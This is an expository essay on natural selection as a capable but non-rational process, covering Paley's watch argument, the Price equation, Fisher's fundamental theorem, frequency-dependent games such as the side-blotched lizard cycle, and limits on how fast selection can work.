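# Evolution as a capable but not rational process, and what it implies for designed agents and successors

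## Selection, design, and the difference between capable and rational

Natural selection is the process by which some inherited variants in a population leave more copies than others and so become more common. Given enough time, it produces eyes, wings, immune systems and brains, which work so well that for centuries most people who considered their origin credited an intelligent maker. Selection is capable in the sense that it reliably produces things that work, but it is not rational, because nothing in the process represents a goal, looks ahead or compares plans. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have all argued from one or the other of these two points. They ask, for instance, whether competition leaves only rational decision-makers, or whether human evolutionary history has any bearing on machines that people train by trial and error. Such arguments need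 a clear account of selection, which usually begins with the comparison between a living thing and a watch.

### Paley, Darwin and the blind watchmaker

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the theologian William Paley argued that we can infer a designer from living things, just as we can infer a watchmaker from a watch found on the ground. One of his best examples was the eye, which he compared to a telescope. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, by the psychologist Edward Wasserman (2025), starts with the same comparison. Paley reasoned that the eye and the telescope give equally good evidence of purpose because both have parts that fit the laws of refraction. His argument was respectable, since a close fit between parts and function does call for an explanation, and nobody had a better one in 1802.

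Charles Darwin had once found Paley's argument conclusive. He changed his mind after discovering natural selection, a second process that produces the same kind of fit. He wrote that we can no longer argue that the hinge of a bivalve shell must have had an intelligent maker, as the hinge of a door has. Paley's observation is still correct, but his inference fails because good workmanship now has two possible causes. The zoologist Richard Dawkins later titled a book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) because natural selection does the watchmaker's work without foresight.

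### Three conditions, and one variant

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

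The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. They don't require genes, since cultural inheritance would work as well. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other.

Lewontin's third principle, that reproductive success is heritable, is a little too strict. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, but in the next generation height makes no difference to success. The population has become taller even though parents did not pass on their success. It is therefore enough for the trait to be heritable, and most later statements of the conditions, including Lewontin's own, reflect this.

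One of Lewontin's examples is simple enough to follow with a pencil. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues copied RNA, a chain molecule that carries genetic information, in a test tube that held only the building blocks and a copying enzyme. Now and then the enzyme made a mistake, and the mistake was copied in its turn. One such mutant could resist a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Suppose that the tube starts with one mutant for every thousand ordinary molecules and that the ingredients do not run out. The ratio of mutant to ordinary molecules after *t* minutes is then

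(1/1000) × 2^(*t*/2.0 − *t*/4.1).

After twenty minutes, ten generations for the mutant, it makes up about 3 per cent of the mixture. After forty minutes it is the majority, at about 55 per cent, and after an hour it has reached nearly 98 per cent. No molecule tried to resist anything. The mutant was a copying error, and the errors arise whether or not they will be of use. Trial and error of this sort, in which new variants appear without regard to whether they will help, is *undirected search*. (Godfrey-Smith points out that selection does not strictly require it. Selection can also act on variation that already leans in a useful direction, but it then explains less of the result.)

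A *lineage* is a line of ancestors and descendants, such as the mutant and all its copies. The *fitness* of a variant is the number of copies or offspring it can be expected to leave. The actual number also depends on luck. A well-made animal may drown young, and this does not make its kind unfit. Fitness also depends on the environment. Without the inhibiting chemical, both kinds of RNA double every minute, and the mutant has no advantage.

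Counting offspring is also not always enough, because it leaves out time. Godfrey-Smith considers two types of organism that each split into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual has two offspring, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by only √2, about 1.41. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. So when generations overlap, fitness has to be a rate of growth. Neither the number of offspring nor the growth rate measures health, happiness or worth.

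### What "rational" would require

*Design*, unlike selection, is production guided by a represented goal and by predictions that somebody makes before building anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, illustrates the difference with two devices for getting food out of water, the sieve that a caddis fly larva makes and the lobster trap that people make. The two look much alike, and there are good reasons for the features of both. Somebody has understood the reasons for the trap's features, discussed them and even written them into a patent application, whereas the reasons for the sieve's features are "not represented anywhere", either in the insect's brain or in the evolutionary process that shaped it.

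According to Walter Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021), to treat a process as an agent is to model it "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". A rational process or agent must also represent the goal, foresee where each option leads, compare the options on that basis, and choose consistently. Evolution doesn't meet the first of these requirements, because it doesn't represent a goal.

Selection has no foresight. In the human retina, the light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerves, which must pass back through the retina to reach the brain, leaving a blind spot where they pass through. An engineer would turn the cells around and reroute the nerves in the same revision. A mutation that turned only the cells would blind its bearer, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, explains in his essay *An Alien God*. Being the first half of an improvement would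 not save the mutation, because a variant spreads or dies out based on its present effects, not on what its descendants might become.

Selection involves something like a comparison of options, but it happens through variants living and dying. An engineer can reject a bridge design on paper, while a bad variant has to exist before selection can eliminate it.

Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* that is inherited through particles in the cell but outside the nucleus. Where mutant and normal particles share a cell, the mutant ones crowd out the normal ones, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. The variant therefore gains among particles while losing among moulds, and the two effects balance each other. A person who ranked one thing both above and below another would be inconsistent, and so irrational, but this charge doesn't apply to the mould because nobody is ranking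 the variants.

People select as well as design. Darwin thought that the man who first picked out a pigeon with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" of the fantail, the show breed that many generations of such choices produced. He called this unconscious selection. Wasserman applies the idea to the violin, citing measurements of the sound holes in 470 instruments. Over several centuries the holes changed from plain circles to the familiar f-shape, and the instruments grew more powerful. The researchers who took the measurements found the change gradual enough that it could have resulted from small accidents in copying, with selection favoring the louder instruments. That may be right, but successive craftsmen who each made one small deliberate adjustment would presumably have left much the same record. Design and selection differ in how the work proceeds, and both can occur in a single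 workshop.

### Why a process can be capable without being rational

A process is *capable* if it reliably produces things that work, however it does so. Selection does well by that standard. Dennett observes that hearts are dependable pumps, and that eyes and ears are dependable sources of information about distant things. If organs counted as good because they survived, explaining their survival by their quality would be circular. Dennett replies that we can measure their quality separately, by ordinary engineering methods. An eagle's sight and an owl's hearing are very sharp by such measures, whatever one believes about their origin.

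Evolution can build complex machinery without foresight because selection is not random, although mutation is. Each mutation that spreads changes which mutations will be useful next. Yudkowsky sets out the steps in a second essay, *The Wonder of Evolution*. A gene A that is slightly useful alone spreads until every member of the population has it. A gene B that is useful only alongside A can then spread too, because A is always present. Next comes a modified A that depends on B, then a gene C that depends on both. Eventually, removing any single part breaks the machine, so it looks as though it must have been assembled all at once. But each change was useful when it spread, and none required knowledge of the next.

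In 1868, Robert MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, objected that on Darwin's theory one need not know how to make a perfect and beautiful machine in order to make it. He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett accepts the description but not the objection. He adds that the mathematician Alan Turing later made the same inversion for arithmetic by showing that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls the general phenomenon *competence without comprehension*. A cuckoo chick, for example, gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it need not know why.

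Dennett does not think the line between competence and comprehension is sharp. As a competence grows, he says, it becomes less convincing to insist that it involves no comprehension. That seems right about animals, and perhaps about machines. It is harder to see how it would apply to selection itself, which is only the fact that some variants out-reproduce others. Selection can produce something that understands, as it did with us, without understanding anything itself.

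Biologists have a saying for the gap between the process of evolution and its products: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." This is Orgel's second rule, named after Leslie Orgel, a chemist who worked on the origin of life. According to the Salk Institute's *Salk Chemical Evolution Scientist Leslie Orgel Dies* (2007), Francis Crick jokingly credited him with it, and people now use it to answer arguments from ignorance, which treat a person's failure to think how something could have evolved as evidence that it didn't.

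The joke drew on laboratory experience. In 1970 Orgel and Spiegelman bred RNA that could tolerate ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Leslie Orgel*, a memoir by two of his colleagues, the original RNA could not replicate at a concentration of 60 micromolar. The evolved RNA multiplied readily at 100 micromolar, and by then it needed the chemical to copy at its best. The memoir links the rule to another laboratory saying, "You get what you select for", which people quote when an experiment of this kind has gone wrong.

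"Cleverer" can only mean more capable here, and even then the rule is easy to overuse. A theory that could fit any observation would have no explanatory value. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the biologist George Williams, who remarked that many people think the rattlesnake's rattle is there for *their* benefit. Selection cannot produce a rattle for that reason. The genes for it must have become more common among rattlesnakes because the rattle benefited those genes, perhaps by keeping heavy animals from stepping on the snake.

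### As many evolutions as populations

There are, as Yudkowsky says, as many evolutions as there are reproducing populations, and they often work against each other. Rabbit genes become more or less common among rabbits, and fox genes among foxes. Foxes have jaws that are good for catching rabbits, which have legs that are good for escaping foxes. A single designer of both animals would be working against himself, like someone who designed a toaster with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away.

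The conflict also occurs within a single organism. The mould with its two kinds of particle is one case, and cancer is another. Lewontin treats a tumour as selection among the cells of a body, in which some cell lineages escape the normal controls, divide faster than their neighbours and crowd them out. These cells can kill the animal they belong to. It is therefore always fair to ask which population and which level someone means when they say that "evolution" favours something.

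### Three separate questions

Selection raises three questions: how well it searches, what kind of agents it makes, and whether its results are good for anyone. People often answer one and believe they have answered another.

The ichneumon wasp stings a caterpillar to paralyse it without killing it, and its larvae then eat the caterpillar alive. This keeps the meat fresh very effectively, but the wasp need not be reasoning. Like the cuckoo chick, it can benefit from a routine whose purpose it never understands. Darwin could not persuade himself that a benevolent God would have created such a creature on purpose. Yudkowsky notes that it would take the wasp almost no extra effort to numb its prey as well. But a gene that did only this would leave no extra copies of itself, so selection would not spread it.

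It is a mistake to infer from something as impressive as the sting that whatever evolves is wise, or that we should take evolution as our model, a conclusion that Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley flatly rejected. MacKenzie made the opposite mistake. He found no wisdom in the process, so he refused to believe it could build anything.

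## What selection increases, and whether it pursues a goal

Natural selection raises a population's average fitness in the simplest case, because fitter variants become more common, but it does not do so in general. If it always did, it would look a good deal like someone trying to increase fitness, which is the obvious candidate for a goal if selection had one. To see where the increase fails, we need an exact account of how averages change.

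### The Price equation

George Price published the standard account in the early 1970s. He compared a population with its descendants one generation later, sorting the ancestors into types numbered by *i*. Let qᵢ be the share of the population in type *i*, wᵢ the fitness of that type, and zᵢ its value for any measurable trait, such as height. A bar marks an average over the population. Offspring may differ from their parents, so let z′ᵢ be the average trait value among the offspring of type *i*.

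The share of the descendants that come from type *i* is its old share, scaled by its relative fitness:

q′ᵢ = qᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

The change in the population's average is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

If we add Σ q′ᵢzᵢ and subtract it again, the total stays the same and we can regroup it:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

The sum of (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ is the *selection term*. It counts only changes in the shares of the types, as if every offspring were exactly like its parent. The sum of q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ) is the *transmission term*, and it counts only the differences between parents and offspring. Putting the formula for q′ᵢ into both gives the Price equation in its usual form:

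Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness, w, and the trait, z. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. E is the average over the population, and Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent.

A population has equal numbers of plants 10 cm and 20 cm tall. The short ones leave one offspring each and the tall ones three, so the tall plants' share rises from a half to three quarters. If offspring grew as tall as their parents, the average height would rise from 15 cm to 17.5 cm. But if the offspring of tall plants reach only 18 cm, three quarters of the new generation are 2 cm shorter than their parents, which lowers the average by 1.5 cm to 16 cm. The selection term is +2.5 cm and the transmission term is −1.5 cm.

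Frank (2012) gives this derivation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* and stresses that the transmission term covers everything except selection, including mutation, a new source of food and a stroke of lightning. The equation is therefore true of any two populations whose members we can match as ancestors and descendants, and critics have objected to this generality. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the equation the equivalent of a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that, to win, you have to score one more goal than the other side. Frank had called it a "mathematical tautology" himself, and he replies that much of mathematics consists in writing the same thing in a more useful way. That is a fair defence of the equation as bookkeeping, but it also means that the equation cannot show that selection has a direction unless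 we add assumptions about fitness and inheritance.

### Fisher's theorem

The trait *z* can be anything, so it can be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread. If offspring also have exactly the fitness of their parents, the transmission term is zero, and the Price equation shrinks to

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

The rise in mean fitness over one generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean. This is a simple form of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, in 1930, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He thought it was comparable to the second law of thermodynamics.

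Suppose two types are equally common, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.1. Each type lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01, and the theorem gives a rise of 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting gives the same rise, because the fitter type's share goes from 50 to 54.5 per cent, which brings the mean to about 1.109.

A variance is never negative, so under these assumptions mean fitness can never fall, but it does stop rising. After 26 generations, the fitter type makes up more than 99 per cent of the population, hardly any variance remains, and mean fitness has almost reached 1.2. That is the fitness of the best type present at the start, which may be far less fit than the best possible type.

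### When mean fitness does not rise

The theorem needs offspring to have the same fitness as their parents, and there are at least three common reasons why they might not.

One is mutation, since most mutations that affect fitness lower it. Take the population above after the fitter type has taken over, and suppose that one in twenty of that type's offspring now carries a mutation that lowers its fitness to 1.0, with no mutations in the other direction. Mean fitness falls from 1.2 to 1.14 and stays there, with 30 per cent of the population belonging to the less fit type. The selection term still adds about 0.0074 to the mean in every generation, but the transmission term subtracts the same amount.

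Mutation can also change which type wins. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each point is a genotype, an organism's full set of genes, and the height of the ground is its fitness. On a tall, narrow peak most mutant offspring fall off the side. On a lower but broader hill most of them land somewhere that will still do. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the biological theory before turning to AI systems that design their successors, and gives a formula for the growth of a population living around a peak. Let f be the height of the peak, *d* the number of dimensions in which genotypes can vary, and ν the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the square of the width of the peak. The population then settles down to multiplying in each generation by

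λ = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

In two dimensions, a peak of height 3 that is no wider than a typical mutation (ν = 1) gives a λ of about 1.15. A peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide (ν = 0.01) gives about 1.81. The lineage on the lower peak takes over, although its best members are a third less fit than the best on the narrow peak. Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*, and Harris cites experiments by Sanjuán and colleagues that confirmed the prediction in evolving viruses.

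A second reason is that the environment changes. Fisher knew this, and never held that mean fitness goes up for ever. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a formula that Fisher gave ten pages after the theorem:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness, measured as a growth rate (births minus deaths). W is the part of the change in M that, under the theorem, is due to selection, D is the rate at which the environment gets worse, and M/C, where C is a constant, is the effect of crowding. Some term like M/C is logically necessary, since a species whose growth rate kept rising would soon exceed what the planet can support.

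A species' environment also includes other species. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes the geneticists Crow and Kimura, who thought that the environment deteriorates mainly because competing species improve. For example, the environment gets worse for foxes when rabbits become faster.

Grafen works out what happens when the best value of a trait moves at a steady speed. The population follows the optimum and, in the long run, trails it by a constant distance. If the optimum moves twice as fast, the gap doubles and the resulting loss of fitness quadruples. Mutation, which did only harm in the earlier example, does some good here because a population without fresh variation could not follow the optimum at all. Once the gap has settled, selection shifts the trait in every generation, but mean fitness does not change.

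The third reason is that a variant's fitness may depend on how common it and its rivals are, which biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, offspring behave as their parents did, and individuals meet at random in a population that is 90 per cent cooperators. A cooperator then has on average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring and a defector has 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 2.89.

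| Generation | Cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Defectors have higher fitness than cooperators in every row, so their share keeps growing and mean fitness falls, reaching 1 when everyone defects. Cooperation can persist when relatives interact with each other, but this population mixes at random.

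The Price equation shows how selection can favour the fitter type at every step and still leave the population worse off. In the first generation, the variance in fitness divided by the mean is about 0.11. If the payoff to each type had stayed the same, mean fitness would have risen by that amount, to 3.00, as the simple theorem predicts. But with more defectors in the population, both types do worse than their parents did, which lowers mean fitness by about 0.19.

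### What Fisher's theorem is about

Fisher's wording did not make clear which of these changes he meant. He claimed that the theorem was exact, but if it describes the whole change in mean fitness, it holds exactly only under very narrow assumptions. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes this mismatch as hard to reconcile. According to *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017), biologists at first accepted with little criticism that mean fitness always increases. Decades later, simple models showed that it can fall, and many biologists concluded that the theorem was wrong and that any talk of maximising fitness was naive.

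Price settled the mathematical question in 1972 by showing that the theorem is correct but covers only part of the change in mean fitness. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes this part as the change that comes from changing gene frequencies while the average effect of each gene stays fixed. It equals the *additive genetic variance* in fitness, roughly the variance that we can account for by adding up the effects of genes one at a time. Fisher called the rest "deterioration of the environment", which is misleading because it includes a good deal that nobody would ordinarily call environment. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* counts mutation as part of this remainder, and in the prisoner's dilemma the remainder includes the effect of the growing number of defectors.

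Researchers still dispute whether the partial result matters. Price was disappointed that it did not establish more. Grafen reports that the mathematical geneticists Ewens and Edwards would prefer a formula for the total change and doubt that Fisher's part of it means much. He replies that Darwin argued that selection improves things, that a mathematical version has to separate the effect of selection from everything else, and that the critics have offered no separation of their own. Gardner adds that the total change would be a poor guide to the future. In the game above, mean fitness is highest when everybody cooperates, but the population moves steadily away from that point.

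Both replies seem right about what Fisher was doing. But accepting them also means accepting the main point, because measuring the population before and after would not show an increase that other changes cancel. The theorem is also incomplete even as an account of selection's contribution. In Grafen's model, selection also raises mean fitness by trimming the extremes on both sides of the optimum, and Fisher's formula leaves this out.

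### Organisms as agents, and selection as one

Grafen treats the theorem as a proposal to adopt two definitions, one of fitness and one of "due to natural selection". Anyone who accepts both can conclude that selection is an improving process, and can also name the quantity that it improves. He regards this link between selection and maximisation as invaluable for understanding why organisms look designed. Gardner takes the further step of calling the individual organism the agent and its own fitness the goal. That works well for the prisoner's dilemma. An individual who cared only about its own number of offspring would defect, and defection is what spreads.

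In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of applying the language of agents to evolution. As Wilson explains in a review also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, one can apply it to the products of selection or to the process itself. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to keep off herbivores is talking about a product, the cactus, as if it had the goal of surviving. Okasha thinks that such talk is often well founded, but that similar talk about the process often leads to confusion. Birch, in the review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, agrees that selection is not an agent and does not reliably maximise any quantity except under restrictive assumptions.

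In the prisoner's dilemma, every defector behaves as if it were maximising its own fitness, but the process as a whole lowers mean fitness from 2.89 to 1. As Frank remarks, nature does not "know" the fitness of anything, though a biologist can calculate it afterwards from the record of which ancestors left which descendants.

Still, failing to reach a goal does not prove that there was no goal. A defender of selection as an agent could say that it tries to raise fitness and that the environment interferes. Consistency is a harder test for this view. An agent who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should prefer *a* to *c*, but some populations behave as if selection had no such ordering.

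### The lizards that play rock-paper-scissors

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of getting mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their females closely. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look like females and sneak matings on other males' territories.

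Each kind of male beats one rival and loses to another. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* explains that orange males drive blue males out in territorial disputes but hold territories too large to watch, so they lose matings to the yellow sneakers, while blue males guard their mates too well for the sneakers to succeed. When orange is common, yellow spreads, then blue, then orange again. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported this cycle in 1996. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* confirmed it with a continuous record of one population from 1990 to 2013, data from three experimental populations and a broader measure of fitness. The cycle is not a general rule for lizards with coloured morphs. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* looked for comparable differences in the behaviour of European wall lizards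 and found none.

*Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (Okasha 2022) analyses such cases with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. If 60 per cent of the population play rock and the rest divide evenly between paper and scissors, paper earns 1.4 on average, rock 1.0 and scissors 0.6, so paper spreads. If 60 per cent play paper instead, scissors earns the most and rock the least. If 60 per cent play scissors, rock earns the most and paper the least. Selection therefore favours paper over rock in the first two populations and rock over paper in the third.

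Mean fitness cannot be the goal here, because selection never changes it. The two players in any encounter share 2 points, so the mean payoff is exactly 1 whatever the mixture, even if selection keeps the population cycling indefinitely.

We could describe selection among the lizards as consistent by counting "paper when rock is common" and "paper when scissors is common" as different options, but imagining selection as a chooser would then add nothing to what we know from the fitnesses. If the options change whenever the population does, the ranking only lists which type has the higher fitness in which mixture, and we need to know the fitnesses to write that list. Economists use similar redescriptions to make human choices consistent, and Birch notes that Okasha himself redescribes options to explain away some apparent irrationality in organisms.

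Frequency dependence can produce a stable balance instead of cycles. In the hawk-dove game, animals compete for a resource worth V. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight, with the winner taking V and the loser losing C. If V is less than C, the population settles where a fraction V/C are hawks. With V = 2 and C = 8 that is a quarter, close to the proportion of aggressive red-headed birds to milder black-headed ones among the Gouldian finches of northern Australia. Hawks and doves then do equally well, and no individual could gain by switching. Okasha accepts that each bird is then well adapted, in the sense that its behaviour is a best response to what the others are doing. But each gets only 0.75 on average, whereas in a population of only doves each would get 1. So organisms at a stable balance can look like sensible agents even when the population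 does worse than it could.

They cannot in the lizard cycle, because at any moment most males are using a strategy that is not the best response. Okasha concludes that selection there does not lead to adaptation, even if no other force is acting. He also mentions that, in the mathematics of continuously varying traits, selection can drive a population to the point where individual fitness is lowest. Nobody knows how often this happens in real populations.

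### Why biologists still talk about agents

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that philosophers who ask whether organisms really are agents have misunderstood the concept's purpose. Biologists who study rabbit numbers let the population take fractional values, although real rabbits come only in whole numbers. Such fictions are justified by the predictions they produce. To predict a trait, a biologist often works out which value would be best, which requires specifying for whom and for what purpose. Fisher's theorem, on this view, supplies the answer, and it does not matter that real traits fall short of the optimum. A large gap between prediction and observation usually means that the biologist has left something out.

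A Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, shows what specifying the goal involves. Birch describes how, at the end of each day, some of the workers seal the nest from the outside and are left to die in the cold. An ant that maximised its own survival and offspring would not do this. In such cases, Gardner assigns organisms the goal of maximising *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own, weighted by how closely they are related. This goal follows from the same mathematics once relatives interact, and its predictions depend on relatedness, which biologists can measure separately, so they did not simply choose the goal to fit the ant.

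Okasha treats something as agent-like only if it has what he calls *unity of purpose*. An organism has this if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal. Some flowering plants partly fail the test. Their mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing bodies, carry genes that make the plant's male organs sterile and so promote the genes' own transmission. Wilson objects that the test is too strict if any conflict disqualifies an organism. Human agents have a good deal of inner conflict, and we could equally say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria. Unity is probably a matter of degree, as he suggests. Selection as a whole would still have very little of it, because it favours both faster foxes and faster rabbits.

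Birch doubts that unity of purpose is enough for agency in any case. The parts of a watch all serve one purpose, but nobody thinks of a watch as an agent. He suggests that people think of organisms as agents because organisms behave flexibly and so face something like real choices. Genes don't, but biologists still find it helpful to imagine a gene choosing among its possible variants. In reality one variant displaces the others across a population, but people find a choice easier to picture than a shift in frequencies. This imaginary chooser is about as close as biologists' useful fictions come to treating selection itself as an agent. It has a clear aim in simple cases, where one variant is fitter whatever the others do. But where each variant beats one rival and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, it would keep changing its choice forever.

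## How far and how fast undirected search can go

Selection is a search that can find things without having a consistent goal. Population geneticists have been calculating the limits of this search since the 1920s, and more recently experimenters have observed it in flasks and computers. The calculations made selection look very slow, but some of the best-known limits turned out to be too strict.

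### The odds against a useful mutation

Most useful mutations disappear soon after they arise, because luck matters far more than a small difference in fitness while copies are few. Bearers of a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage leave on average 1.03 offspring for every one that others leave. If the number of offspring varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution), the first bearer has about a 36 per cent chance of leaving no copies of the mutation, compared with 37 per cent for a mutation with no advantage.

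The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the overall odds in 1927. Let *s* be the advantage, here 0.03, and *p* the probability that the mutation escapes extinction. It dies out only if every copy that the first bearer leaves founds a line that dies out, which gives

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When *s* and *p* are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)p + p²/2. The equation then reduces to sp = p²/2, so p = 2s, or 6 per cent. The result does not depend on population size, because luck mostly decides whether the mutation survives while it is still rare.

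A mutation that survives this stage spreads steadily but slowly. The ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows by a factor of about 1 + s in each generation. It must rise from about 1/N, where N is the population size, to about N, which is a factor of N² and takes 2 ln(N)/s generations. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives 768 generations for a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000. For humans, at 25 years to a generation, that would be about 19,000 years.

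The population may also have to wait for the mutation. With a million individuals and one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular change arises about once in a hundred generations. Since it dies out 94 per cent of the time, the average wait for an occurrence that spreads is around 1,700 generations.

Complex machinery takes even longer to evolve, because genes that depend on each other have to spread one after another. If gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage only alongside gene A, and 1 per cent of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand.

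### Haldane's cost of selection

Even though each mutation may take thousands of generations to spread, evolution could still be rapid if enough mutations were spreading at once. In 1957 Haldane proposed a limit on this too, based on the number of deaths needed for selection to spread each mutation.

He called a death *selective* if it helps a favoured variant to replace its rival. Let *x* be the share of the population that has the new variant. The other N(1 − x) individuals each have an extra chance *s* of dying, so there are sN(1 − x) selective deaths in a generation. Since *x* grows at the rate sx(1 − x), the total over the whole replacement, or *sweep*, comes to N × ln(1/x₀), where x₀ is the share at the start. The total doesn't depend on the advantage *s*, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes proportionally longer.

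If a gene variant starts with a share of one in 10,000, the selective deaths needed for one sweep total about 9 times the population in organisms with one copy of each gene, and about 18 times in a typical case with two copies. Haldane allowed up to 30 times. He also assumed that a species could sustain selective deaths of at most 10 per cent of the population per generation, which gives one sweep every 300 generations. When data from the 1960s suggested that proteins had changed faster than this, the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the changes were neutral and had spread by chance.

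*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) traces the later history of the argument. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that had every favoured variant at once, and such an individual probably does not exist. Warren Ewens redid the calculation with the best individual likely to be alive, and for variants with a 1 per cent advantage the interval fell from 300 generations to about 20. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein based their calculations on how many spare offspring a population has, which requires no ideal individual. If each adult leaves *k* young for selection to act on, sweeps must be at least ln(1/x₀)/ln(k) generations apart, where x₀ is the variant's starting frequency. Haldane's 10 per cent corresponds to *k* = 1.1 and an interval of 97 generations. If half of all deaths could be selective, *k* would be 2 and the interval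 would be 13 generations.

A good deal therefore depends on the 10 per cent figure, which was based on very little data. Matheson and colleagues estimated the share of deaths that were selective from an experiment that grew 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight combinations of site, water and crowding. The share ranged from 8.5 to 95 per cent. The plants did not grow in natural conditions, and a species with fewer offspring might have much less to spare. Even so, 300 generations is no longer a sound limit for species in general. Selection is still limited by a finite surplus of offspring, and how fast it can go depends on when in life the deaths happen and how the population replaces its losses.

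Sweeps can also interfere with each other when their genes lie close together on a chromosome. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* estimates that this interference becomes important at about one sweep every two generations per Morgan, a length of chromosome on which we expect one crossover per generation. The human genome is roughly 35 Morgans long, so the threshold would be about seventeen sweeps per generation, thousands of times Haldane's rate.

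### Copying errors and the error threshold

Selection must also keep what it has already built. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a sequence could be before copying errors destroyed it faster than selection could preserve it. Suppose that the best sequence has L letters, that each letter has a probability *u* of being miscopied, and that the best sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its competitors. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). The best sequence keeps its place only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1, and so only if

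L < ln(σ)/u

With one error per hundred letters and a tenfold advantage, the limit, called the *error threshold*, is 230 letters. At 300 letters, only 5 per cent of copies are perfect. Even with its tenfold advantage, the sequence then leaves half as many perfect copies as a competitor leaves copies of any kind, so it vanishes although it is by far the fittest. This makes the origin of life harder to explain, because accurate copying needs enzymes, and the genes for such enzymes seem too long to survive inaccurate copying.

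### How many bits per generation?

In 1961 Kimura proposed measuring the effect of selection in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all the eyes blue, the species has gained one bit. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates and defends a limit on this gain that Worden first published in 1995. If each pair has *n* offspring, of which two survive, selection can add at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen, and it covers all the species' traits combined.

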